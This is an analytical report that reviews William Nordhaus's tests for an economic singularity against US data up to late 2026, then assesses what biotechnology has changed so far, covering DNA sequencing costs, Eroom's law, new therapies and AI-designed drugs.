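Firms can also reorganise production so that it no longer depends on the weak link. Once factories gave each machine its own motor, for example, they no longer needed a better way to turn the overhead shafts. Gwern Branwen's *‘tech economics’ directory* similarly argues that companies that have not yet rethought their office procedures pay for software that imitates a clerk clicking through forms.

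Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and treat new methods only as better ways to do them. In their published instructions for the car industry, they asked ChatGPT for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. This leaves out every task that redesign has eliminated since then, so the data cannot show how often firms escape a weak link by redesigning the work to eliminate it. They also considered a model in which new products require new tasks, and report that it was much more complicated but gave many of the same predictions.

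New tasks can also counteract automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would win this race because they would also take over the job of automating tasks.

### An elasticity that changes

The elasticity between capital and labour can rise even if the elasticity between tasks stays at 0.3. When wages rise, firms hand more tasks to machines, which makes capital a better substitute for labour than it would be if the division of tasks were fixed. If machines could do every task at a reasonable cost, they could replace people completely, even if the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Growth can then explode even without Nordhaus's condition that the elasticity start above 1. Coey also thinks AI may change the assumptions about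 research, for instance by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

Nordhaus uses an aircraft to illustrate how much the last tasks matter. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time", yet he expected productivity to grow only a little faster. Nordhaus thought that if the first prediction were true, the second would be false. In Jones and Tonetti's model both can be true for decades, because people can build a machine for a task well before it is cheap enough to use.

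Bayesian Investor expects that once machines can do people's work, the remaining weak links will be things like energy. Nordhaus is not very worried about physical limits. The energy needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s, and he thinks other processes could in theory make similar savings. Land is harder to economise on, and Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more of it.

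## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity, with data to 2026

Energy and land would become the main limits on growth only after machines had taken over most work. Nordhaus tested whether the US economy was moving in that direction. In his model, several ordinary economic statistics start to change as a singularity approaches, so he looked for those changes in US data.

Nordhaus's list of tests changed between versions of the paper. Futurism described a version with seven indicators, two of them met. One of the seven was capital goods prices falling ever faster. The forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also lists accelerating wages. The January 2017 draft has six tests. It omits those two but includes one for productivity gains that official figures miss. The version published in an American Economic Association journal in 2021 has the same six.

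In the 2017 draft, which uses data ending between 2012 and 2015, Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is "not near". In the introduction to the 2021 version, reproduced in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), he calls this conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the six tests every month, along with others it has added, such as interest rates and electricity generation. For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019, then simulate how far the indicator could have drifted by chance if the trend had stopped in 2010. A value above 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95 percent as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated six of its twelve indicators neutral, four mild and two strong,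 and saw no decisive evidence overall.

### Substitution between capital and labour

Growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates without limit only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. He estimated this elasticity by comparing capital per worker with capital's share of income. If both rise, firms seem to find it easy to replace workers with machines.

In the 2017 draft, this gives an elasticity of 1.08 for 1948–2014, with 0.93 before 1965 and 1.19 afterwards. But these estimates assume that new technology has not steadily favoured either capital or labour. When Nordhaus allowed for a steady bias, his estimate for the whole period fell to 0.66. A rising capital share can come from easy substitution or from inventions that favour capital. Nordhaus could not separate the two with his data, and he rated the test ambiguous.

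He estimated the elasticity for information-processing equipment at 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 after 2000, when the figure for computers was 0.60. Software stayed above 1, at 1.25. So the equipment whose price was falling fastest had begun to make up a smaller share of the total value of capital.

Stanford's researchers dropped this test because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) proposes a simpler test, treating a fall in labour's share of income as a "surefire marker" that firms are adopting AI agents, because the share would stay constant if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were exactly 1. But labour's share was falling long before AI agents existed, so a further fall cannot be a sure sign that firms are adopting them.

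An economy could also fail this test and still be heading for a singularity. Farboodi and colleagues note that Nordhaus assumes easy substitution and capital that improves at a fixed pace. In their model, which needs neither assumption, data and machines each produce only limited growth alone, but together they make output infinite in a finite time.

### Productivity growth

Faster productivity growth is the central prediction of Nordhaus's model, though he considered it weak evidence of a singularity because productivity can rise for many reasons. In his 2017 draft, he reported that total factor productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, and he rated the test clearly negative.

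US productivity growth has picked up since then. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune (2026), reporting on the bureau's 5 November release, puts average growth at 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. After nearly seven years of faster growth, output per hour is about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

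These figures are for labour productivity, not total factor productivity, and they are subject to revision. The November release put third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and raised the second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. In July, before that release, Stanford's researchers rated both labour and total factor productivity neutral. Their comparison period includes the internet boom, so growth has to be unusually fast to stand out.

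### Why productivity has picked up

Economists disagreed in 2026 about how much of the improvement came from AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Stanford lab, estimated productivity growth of about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average. He argued that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, as his J-curve predicts.

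Part of his evidence was that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing. Fewer workers producing the same output means higher productivity, but the revision does not explain why firms hired so few people. A harvest should also make growth speed up, but the official growth rate for the year to late 2026 is below his estimate for 2025.

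CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent rise in US productivity resembles the recovery after 2009 more than the boom of the 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year, compared with a norm of 3 percent. After 2009, productivity rose mainly because firms were using less labour. Economists cited in The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) blame weak hiring partly on trade and immigration policy, which reduced demand for workers and their supply. They also say firms investing in AI were unsure how many people they would need.

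In the latest quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent, faster than CSIS's norm but slower than the 1990s boom. Hours rose by 0.1 percent, so firms produced more with almost the same amount of labour.

AI's contribution to productivity growth is limited by how much people use it at work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was involved in 5.7 percent of US working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, output per hour would have been about 1.4 percent higher, far less than the 5 percent gained since 2019. Use has probably grown since mid-2025, and AI may account for a larger part of the most recent growth. But the faster average growth since 2019 includes almost three years before ChatGPT existed, so AI chatbots cannot explain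 all of it.

Spending on AI can also raise output even if AI makes no one more productive. Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth*, reports that some economists credited this spending with half or more of US growth in 2025, while others found little effect. The dispute is mostly about imports. If a company buys $1 billion of foreign chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so the purchase adds nothing to US output.

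Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the same spending to infer what companies expect. The five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. In their model, investment on this scale makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This is evidence that the firms expect very large gains, but they could be wrong.

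### Capital's share of income

As machines take over production, their owners should receive a growing share of income, approaching 100 percent. Nordhaus counted all income other than labour compensation as capital's share. In the 2017 draft, he found that this share had risen economy-wide by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so he rated the test positive. In his simulation, economic growth passes 20 percent a year when the share passes 80 percent. He projected this for around 2100, give or take 20 years.

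According to the November 2026 release, labour's share of output outside farming fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves about 47 percent for capital. At Nordhaus's rate, the time to reach 80 percent is

(80 − 47) / 0.47 ≈ 70 years

which gives a date of about 2097. His estimate for business outside farming was slightly lower, at 0.42 points a year, which gives 79 years. The threshold of 80 percent is also less firm than it looks, because it comes from a single simulation.

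Revisions make the trend harder to read. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) gave labour's share in the second quarter as 52.9 percent. The record low in November was 53.0 percent, so statisticians must have raised the second-quarter figure by then. They have also revised definitions and past data since 2017. We therefore cannot simply add the latest value to Nordhaus's chart, where capital's share never exceeds 42 percent, and treat the difference as growth in capital's share.

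Capital's share of income can rise for reasons other than machines replacing people. Firms that face less competition can charge more above their costs, and the extra profit counts as capital income. Daily Sabah names weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad as causes of the long decline in labour's share. Housing accounts for part of the rise in capital's share across the whole economy, but for much less of the rise in the business figures, which leave out owner-occupied homes. Capital's share can also rise in the short term because pay often lags behind output. Hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter, while productivity rose at 3.6 percent.

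Slow wage growth is a reason to doubt that the fall in labour's share signals the kind of singularity Nordhaus described. In his simulation wages soar, but real hourly pay in the US rose only 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Slow wage growth alongside a falling labour share fits weaker bargaining power or greater market power better. It also fits the model of Farboodi and colleagues, in which wages eventually stagnate, so it does not rule out every kind of singularity.

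Stanford's researchers rate the rise in capital's share as strong evidence. However, their method holds the earlier trend flat after 2010, so a rise that only continues the old trend can get the same rating. They also calculate how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, including those at every supplier. This measure would reach 100 percent if machines could build more machines without any human labour. For electronics it is flat or falling slightly. I give this more weight than the overall capital share, because self-reproducing machines would be most likely to appear first in electronics.

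### Capital relative to output

Nordhaus expected quality-adjusted capital to grow faster and faster relative to output as a singularity approached. He rated this test negative in the 2017 draft because the ratio of private capital to output fell by 0.5 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2 percent in the 1990s and 0.2 percent from 2000 to 2012. Computers grew much faster than output, by 21 percent a year in the 1990s and 6 percent afterwards, but they were too small a part of total capital to raise the overall ratio.

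The Stanford lab left this test out because a singularity could raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. The ratio rises if firms build up capital before it produces much. Later, each unit of capital should produce more and more, which lowers the ratio. In Nordhaus's equation for the final stage, output grows in proportion to quality-adjusted capital, so even on his definition the ratio would eventually stop rising.

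The AI investment boom makes the ratio of capital to output especially hard to interpret now. The five technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, which equals a little over 1 percent of US output, though they spent some of it abroad. If they have built more data centres than they can use, the ratio will rise for a while, as it would if machines were starting to take over production.

### The share of information capital

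If information capital eventually does nearly all the producing, it should also come to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus measured its share of all private fixed assets, at current prices:

| Share of private fixed assets | 1960 | 1990 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.8 percent | 4.5 percent | 3.7 percent |
| of which computers | 0.0 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.5 percent |
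| Intellectual property, including software and research | 2.8 percent | 4.6 percent | 6.4 percent |
| of which software | 0.0 percent | 0.7 percent | 1.6 percent |

Nordhaus rated the test positive but projected that information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent. Equipment and intellectual property together rose from 4.6 to 10.1 percent over those 52 years. If their share kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would pass 80 percent around 2150.

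By July 2026, information-processing equipment's share of business equipment had returned to its level of the early 2000s. Stanford's researchers rate this as mild evidence. They rate the growing share of software and research in business assets as strong evidence, though this too continues an older trend. Their percentages are not comparable with Nordhaus's, because his total includes housing.

The large AI building boom has only brought equipment back to its share of two decades ago. The share is measured in current prices, so falling computer prices hold it down even when firms install far more computing. A chip shortage would raise the share without adding any computing. The share also measures firms' spending, not their earnings, and computers' share of business income has fallen since the dotcom boom.

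### Productivity outside information technology

Official statistics might miss much of the improvement in computers and software. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that this was hiding a productivity boom. Nordhaus replied that any missed improvement in business technology should appear in the measured productivity of the businesses that use it. If an airline's software improves more than the statistics record, the airline will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured total factor productivity will rise.

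The 2017 draft reports that total factor productivity in computers and electronics grew 7.6 percent a year from 1987 to 2014. Growth was 2.7 percent a year in air transport but close to zero in many industries, and it did not generally accelerate after 2000. Nordhaus therefore rated this test negative as well.

Consumer technology needs a separate check, since households do not use it to make products that statisticians measure. Nordhaus put household purchases of this technology at about 2.5 percent of output. He calculated that if the figures missed 10 percentage points of improvement a year, they would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 points. The correct answer is 0.25 points, which is more than a third of the recent pickup in labour productivity. Even so, Nordhaus meant 10 points as an upper limit, and a quarter of a point a year is far too little to hide a singularity.

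More recent evidence on business is mixed. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* cites a 2025 Goldman Sachs analysis that found the pickup in productivity growth concentrated in technology and related fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. Some of these fields use information technology rather than produce it, so gains there are the kind this test is meant to detect. But a consultant's output is hard to measure, and Nordhaus relied mainly on industries whose output is measured better. In manufacturing, one of those industries, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Goldman also found larger gains at the fastest-growing "superstar" companies, which could reflect either better technology or greater market power.

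| Test | Result in the 2017 draft | Evidence by late 2026 | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous: 1.08 or 0.66, depending on assumptions | No regularly updated estimate | Inventions that favour capital |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Labour productivity up 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, against 1.5 percent before | Weak hiring, more equipment per worker |
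| Rising capital share | Positive: 80 percent around 2100 | About 47 percent; 80 percent around 2097 | Market power, weaker unions, pay lagging output |
| Rising capital-output ratio | Negative | Heavy AI investment, but the test's direction is disputed | Building more than firms can use |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive: more than 100 years away | Software and research still rising; equipment back to its early-2000s share | AI investment boom, chip prices |
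| Faster productivity growth outside information technology | Negative | Gains in some business services, little in manufacturing | Poorly measured services, market power |

### How early the tests could give warning

The two tests Nordhaus rated positive in 2017 correspond to the two indicators the Stanford lab rates as strong in 2026. Productivity growth has improved but still looks ordinary by the lab's standard. AI changed enormously in those nine years, so either it has not yet affected the economy much or the tests respond slowly.

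Critics suspect the second. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objects that Nordhaus relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. Another takes the tests to show that productivity is not accelerating and that the trends that do point towards a singularity would take a century or more to produce one, but would still put a meaningful probability on a singularity arriving soon.

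An approaching singularity would make capital's share rise at an increasing pace, so a projection based on the years before that happens will always put the singularity too far away. Replacing the straight-line projection with one based on proportional growth would not correct this. On a straight line, capital's share would take 70 years to reach 80 percent. If the ratio of capital income to labour income instead kept growing at its present proportional rate, it would take about 80 years.

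The tests could also turn positive very late, since AI might improve enormously before firms adopt it. Nordhaus expected plenty of warning, but that was in a model where information capital takes decades to become dominant.

Nordhaus's defence is that he meant the tests as a "running scoreboard" that people could update as new data arrived, not as a single forecast. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about an early version of the paper, notes that the data contradicted four of his six predictions, but says the work "sets a good standard for future efforts". It challenges readers to produce a simple economic model of a singularity that fits the data better.

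However, the tracker's usefulness depends on where its thresholds are set. Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in an earlier edition and mild by July, although its July note still described rates as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". Higher interest rates could mean that people expect to be much richer and see less reason to save, but heavier government borrowing can raise them too. A change in one rating is therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity. A rise in the capital share of electronics, together with faster productivity growth in well-measured industries that use AI, would be much harder to explain by borrowing, weak hiring or market power.

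## What biotechnology has changed so far

Nordhaus's tests concern computers and software. There are no similar tests for biotechnology, which uses living cells and their molecules to make products, but we can compare the cost of its tools with what people have made with them. The cost of reading DNA has fallen even faster than the cost of computing. Yet for sixty years, medical research produced fewer and fewer new drugs per dollar spent.

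### Reading and writing DNA

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism, and sequencing it means reading the order of its chemical units, called bases. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the first human sequence, finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The often-quoted $3 billion was the planned US budget for the entire Human Genome Project, which also paid for work on other organisms and on ethics.

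The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funds since 2001. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the series, sequencing a genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. That is a 190,000-fold fall. At the pace of Moore's law, the cost would have fallen about 1,300-fold over the same period.

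| Date | Cost of a human genome | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | production cost |
| 2006 | $14 million | production cost |
| January 2008 | $3 million | production cost |
| Late 2015 | under $1,500 | production cost |
| 2022 | $500 | production cost |
| August 2025 | $200 | manufacturer's figure |
| February 2026 | $100 | manufacturer's figure |
| October 2026 | $60 | manufacturer's figure |

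Much of the fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome came in a few years. In January 2008, sequencing laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once, and the cost dropped from about $3 million to $750,000 within the year. But between late 2015 and 2022, it halved only about every four years, which is slower than Moore's law.

The last three figures in the table come from Illumina (2025), Complete Genomics (2026) and Ultima Genomics (2026), which all sell sequencing machines. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because NHGRI counts labour, administration and equipment, while manufacturers often quote little more than the cost of supplies. Complete Genomics lists its machine at $800,000 and says it can process 28,000 genomes a year. If that price is spread over three years, the machine costs about $10 per genome at full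 capacity, but $267 if a laboratory sequences only 1,000 a year.

These figures exclude the cost of working out what the sequence means for a patient. Human Longevity (2026) charges $599 for a genome with an AI interpretation, several times what the manufacturers say the sequencing costs. Sequencing is therefore a shrinking part of the price, and making it free would save the customer little.

Writing DNA has become cheaper far more slowly. The biologist Rob Carlson, who has tracked these prices, put the cost of a made-to-order gene at more than $10 per base around 2000. By the late 2010s suppliers charged less than 10 cents, and list prices have fallen little since. At 7 cents a base, the DNA for one human genome would cost about $210 million, not counting the cost of joining the pieces together.

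Errors partly explain this difference. A laboratory can read the same stretch of DNA thirty times and correct mistakes by taking the most common reading at each position. A machine that writes DNA adds one base after another, so mistakes accumulate. If each step succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, 37 percent of strands 200 bases long will be perfect, but fewer than 1 percent of strands 1,000 bases long will be. Suppliers therefore make short pieces, join them and check the result.

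### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three co-authors found that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. That is a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

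They suggested four main causes:

- A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, which stay on the market. They compared this to having to write songs better than the Beatles' when every Beatles record is free.
- Regulators tighten the rules after each safety scandal and seldom loosen them again.
- Companies tended to respond to competition by adding people and projects.
- Researchers overestimated how much they would gain from testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target.

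In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell later put most weight on the first cause and a version of the last. When a patent expires, rival firms can sell copies of the drug at about a tenth of the price. These copies have grown from a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent now. Companies have little reason to develop another drug for a disease that an old one treats well, so they work on diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

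This explanation makes Eroom's law less gloomy than it looks, because the old drugs still work and patients get them cheaply. Robert Gordon similarly argued that some of the largest improvements, such as running water, can happen only once. But the explanation also means that researchers are now using better tools on harder problems, so falling tool costs are a poor guide to future results.

Researchers also lack good ways to predict what will work in people. Before a human trial they rely on models of the disease, such as mice with tumours or cells in a dish. Scannell argues that the accuracy of these models usually matters more than how many candidates researchers can test. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the true value of candidate drugs follows a bell curve, and the model's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with it. If researchers choose the top scorer among *N* candidates,

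expected value of the chosen drug = *ρ* × *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is how far the best of *N* random draws typically lies above the average, in standard deviations.

| Candidates tested | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.30 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

The best of 10,000 candidates under the least accurate model (1.16) is slightly worse than the best of 100 under the most accurate one (1.25). In Scannell's account, drug research likewise came to test more candidates with less accurate models. The models that predicted well, such as those for bacterial infections and high blood pressure, led to good drugs and so fell out of commercial use. The remaining models were for diseases where they predict badly.

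### Whether the decline has stopped

The number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. Scannell reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until then, and that annual approvals have since roughly doubled.

Part of the improvement comes from a shift toward drugs for diseases with simple genetic causes. Genetic methods help most with these diseases because researchers can model them accurately and identify the patients who have them. Such diseases are often rare, and the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen, so doubling the number of new drugs does not necessarily double the number of people helped.

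The rise in approvals has levelled off. The FDA's main drug centre approved 59 new drugs in 2018, 37 in 2022 and 50 in 2024. Research spending kept growing over those years, so the number of new drugs per research dollar has probably stopped rising and may have fallen again. Eroom's law, the steady decline in that number, no longer describes the trend, but the industry has recovered only a small part of the hundredfold loss.

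### The "myth of the biotech revolution"

Two papers from researchers in Britain had already questioned whether biotechnology was transforming medicine, at a time when expectations were high. According to BioEdge, Tony Blair had made biotechnology a key part of his science policy, and Californians had just approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, found that output had grown more slowly than spending on research and development across a range of indicators. They concluded that medical biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier technologies had, and that policymakers had badly overestimated its speed. Hopkins, Martin and colleagues (2007) came to the same conclusion in a longer study with the same main title, which looked at technological, clinical and organisational change. They found that biotechnology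 had been slow to produce important new medicines.

The first paper compares each year's new drugs with that year's spending, but drugs take a decade or more to develop, so they result from earlier, smaller budgets. If spending doubles in ten years and each drug takes ten years, this comparison makes research look half as productive as it was. That could mislead anyone looking at a period when spending has just started to rise quickly. It cannot explain Eroom's law, though, because when spending grows steadily, the comparison understates productivity by the same factor every year and does not produce a decline.

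Output may not need to keep pace with spending, since the tenth billion dollars may achieve less than the first and still achieve a lot. The two papers show that biotechnology did not make drug research more efficient, although many of its promoters had promised it would. The papers do not show how much the resulting drugs changed medicine.

The economist Michael Darby had argued the opposite at a 2002 conference, which *Science & Cents* (Duca and Yücel, 2003) describes. He called biotechnology a "metamorphic" revolution, one that creates new industries instead of perfecting existing products. He also said many of the benefits of such revolutions come late, after most of the early firms have failed and the industry has matured. On his view, poor results in 2004 were to be expected.

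The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both expected the benefits to take decades. Borsato and Llerena (2024), in *Inside the Biotech*, offer a way to combine the two views. They agree with the two "myth" papers that the science advanced step by step, since the methods for combining DNA from different organisms mostly extended existing knowledge. They attribute the real break with the past to several changes working together. Around 1980 the US cut taxes on capital gains, let pension funds invest in new companies and pushed universities to patent their discoveries. In 1983 it added incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases. Without such changes, the companies that turned the science into products might never have raised the money they needed.

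### Therapies since 2007

| Technology | Early milestone | First major approvals |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines | Mice make a protein from injected mRNA, 1990 | 2020 |
| GLP-1 drugs | Researchers identify the hormone, 1980s | 2005 for diabetes, 2014 for obesity |
| CRISPR gene editing | Researchers show it can cut chosen DNA, 2012 | 2023 |

mRNA vaccines deliver genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a harmless piece of a virus. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech in December. Earlier vaccines had all taken about four years or more to develop.

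The design took days because it built on thirty years of work. Testing and manufacturing took almost all the rest of the year, and governments sped them up by paying in advance and letting companies overlap stages they would normally do in sequence. Estimates of the lives saved by all COVID-19 vaccines differ widely. One prominent study estimated 14 to 20 million in the first year alone, and a later one estimated about 2.5 million through 2024. Even the lower figure is large for a single group of products. Scannell uses these vaccines to show that averages mislead, because most new drugs help a little and a very few help enormously.

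**GLP-1 drugs** imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and helps control blood sugar. In a large trial, people taking semaglutide, sold as Wegovy for obesity, lost about 15 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2 percent on a placebo. In a November 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in eight American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug. Gallup's surveys found that adult obesity in the US fell from 39.9 percent in 2022 to 37.0 percent in 2025, but people reported their own height and weight, and the drugs may not explain all of the fall.

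The science behind GLP-1 drugs took decades, but their use then spread quickly. Their sales were large enough to affect Denmark's economy. The pharmaceutical industry, led by Novo Nordisk, which makes the GLP-1 drug semaglutide, accounted for most of the country's growth in 2023. Denmark's economy is small, however, and the same sales would barely affect US output.

In late 2023, Britain and the US approved Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them with CRISPR and return them after chemotherapy has cleared space in the bone marrow. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crisis for at least a year. But treatment takes months and costs $2.2 million in the US, and by late 2025 fewer than a hundred patients had received the approved product.

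In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia went further and treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene editor designed for his mutation. They had it ready in about six months. He improved but still needed monitoring, and a single patient cannot show how well the approach works in general.

These cases support Nightingale and Martin on timing. Even CRISPR, the fastest, took eleven years to reach an approved treatment. The cases fit less well with the idea that the effects are incremental, because a drug that cuts body weight by 15 percent is a large advance over what doctors had before. The delay also doesn't mean biotechnology is unimportant, since electric motors took about forty years to raise productivity in factories.

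### Drugs designed with AI

The most obvious way for computing to speed up biotechnology is through drug design. To see how much difference it could make, we need to know where drugs fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, followed trials from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Main purpose | Chance of passing | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety | 52.0 percent | 2.3 years |
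| Phase II | First good test of whether it works | 28.9 percent | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | Confirmation in many patients | 57.8 percent | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | Approval | 90.6 percent | 1.3 years |
| Whole process | | 7.9 percent | 10.5 years |

At the 2002 conference, the economist Henry Grabowski had put the chance of approval at 22 percent and the cost of a new drug at about $800 million. The two success rates come from different samples of companies, so the difference between them doesn't show that the rate fell by that much. But comparing them gives no evidence that two decades of better tools made failure less common.

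A 2024 study by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at molecules that AI-focused companies had discovered. Of 24 that completed phase I, 21 succeeded, which is far above average. Of ten that completed phase II, four did. If those rates held up and nothing else changed, the chance of approval would be

0.875 × 0.40 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 18 percent

or more than double the usual figure. The phase II result could easily be luck, however. With four successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Companies may also choose easier or better-understood targets for their first AI projects.

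Scannell had predicted in the same essay that AI would bring only modest gains in the near term, because it helps most with chemistry and least with knowing which biological mechanism to target. The early results fit this prediction. A well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave as intended in the body, which is mostly what phase I tests. AI-discovered drugs have not clearly done better in phase II, where success depends on whether the theory of the disease is right.

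Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the strongest AI drug candidates because AI helped to choose its target as well as design the molecule. In a trial of 71 people with a fatal lung disease, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Fewer than twenty people took that dose, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger trial. Another drug, zasocitinib, succeeded in late-stage psoriasis trials in 2025, but its designers relied heavily on physical simulation, and people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Other AI drug candidates have failed. At the start of 2026, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

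Doubling the success rate would offset only a small part of Eroom's law, the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending. If it also doubled the number of drugs per dollar, it would reverse about nine years of the sixty-year decline. Reversing the whole decline would take more than six doublings.

### Recombinant DNA as a general-purpose technology

If biotechnology is a general-purpose technology, it should have spread beyond medicine and led to further inventions in other industries. The best candidate for such a technology is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different sources, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed in the 1970s and patented from 1980.

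Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, used patents to test whether recombinant DNA was a general-purpose technology. They predicted that the Cohen–Boyer patents would differ from a control group of patents with similar origins in how well the technology combined with others, how widely it applied, and how sharply it broke with earlier work. The control group matters because any successful university patent may look impressive on its own. They concluded that patent data may reveal the characteristics of a general-purpose technology and described recombinant DNA as a credible candidate.

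Patent researchers usually measure breadth with an index:

generality = 1 − (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + ... )

where each *s* is the share of later citations that come from one field of technology. If all the citations come from a single field, the index is 0, and if they are spread evenly over ten fields, it is 0.9. A high score shows that inventors in many fields built on the patent. It does not measure how much those industries produced as a result.

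Outside medicine, some uses spread fast. Farmers in the US began planting genetically engineered crops widely in 1996, and these now cover more than 90 percent of the country's maize, soybean and cotton land. Farmers could plant the new seeds on their existing farms, much as people can use a chatbot on a phone they already own. Engineered microbes also make enzymes for detergents and cheese. Genetic engineering itself spread less evenly between places. *The spatial diffusion and adoption of rDNA methods* traces it from the San Francisco Bay area to other American cities and finds that it spread more readily where people had related knowledge or social ties to earlier users, as one would expect of a method that people had to learn from one another.

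### Biotechnology's share of output

Estimates of how much biotechnology adds to the economy vary more than twentyfold, mostly because people count different things. Many use the term "bioeconomy", which can mean anything from genetically engineered products alone to everything that comes from plants and animals.

Carlson estimated that revenue from genetically engineered products in the US was at least $324 billion in 2012, about 2 percent of output. The US National Academies used a wider definition, which included research and some products that depend on biological data, and added the effects on suppliers and on workers' spending. The European Commission's researchers included farming, fishing, forestry, food and paper. A study for EuropaBio, the European biotechnology industry's association, counted only the biotechnology industry.

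| Estimate | What it covers | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| EuropaBio, EU, 2022 | The biotechnology industry | about 0.2 percent |
| Carlson, US, 2012 | Revenue from genetically engineered products | about 2 percent |
| National Academies, US, 2016 | A broad range of life-science activity, with knock-on effects | about 5 percent |
| European Commission, EU, recent years | Everything based on biological materials | about 5 percent |

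The last two figures match only by coincidence, since most of the European total would have existed without modern biotechnology. Carlson's figure is closer to what biotechnology adds to the economy, but revenue overstates this because it includes materials that firms buy from others. Even within medicine, it is hard to decide what counts as biotechnology. Among GLP-1 drugs, Novo Nordisk makes semaglutide with engineered yeast, while Eli Lilly makes tirzepatide, which does much the same thing, by chemical synthesis.

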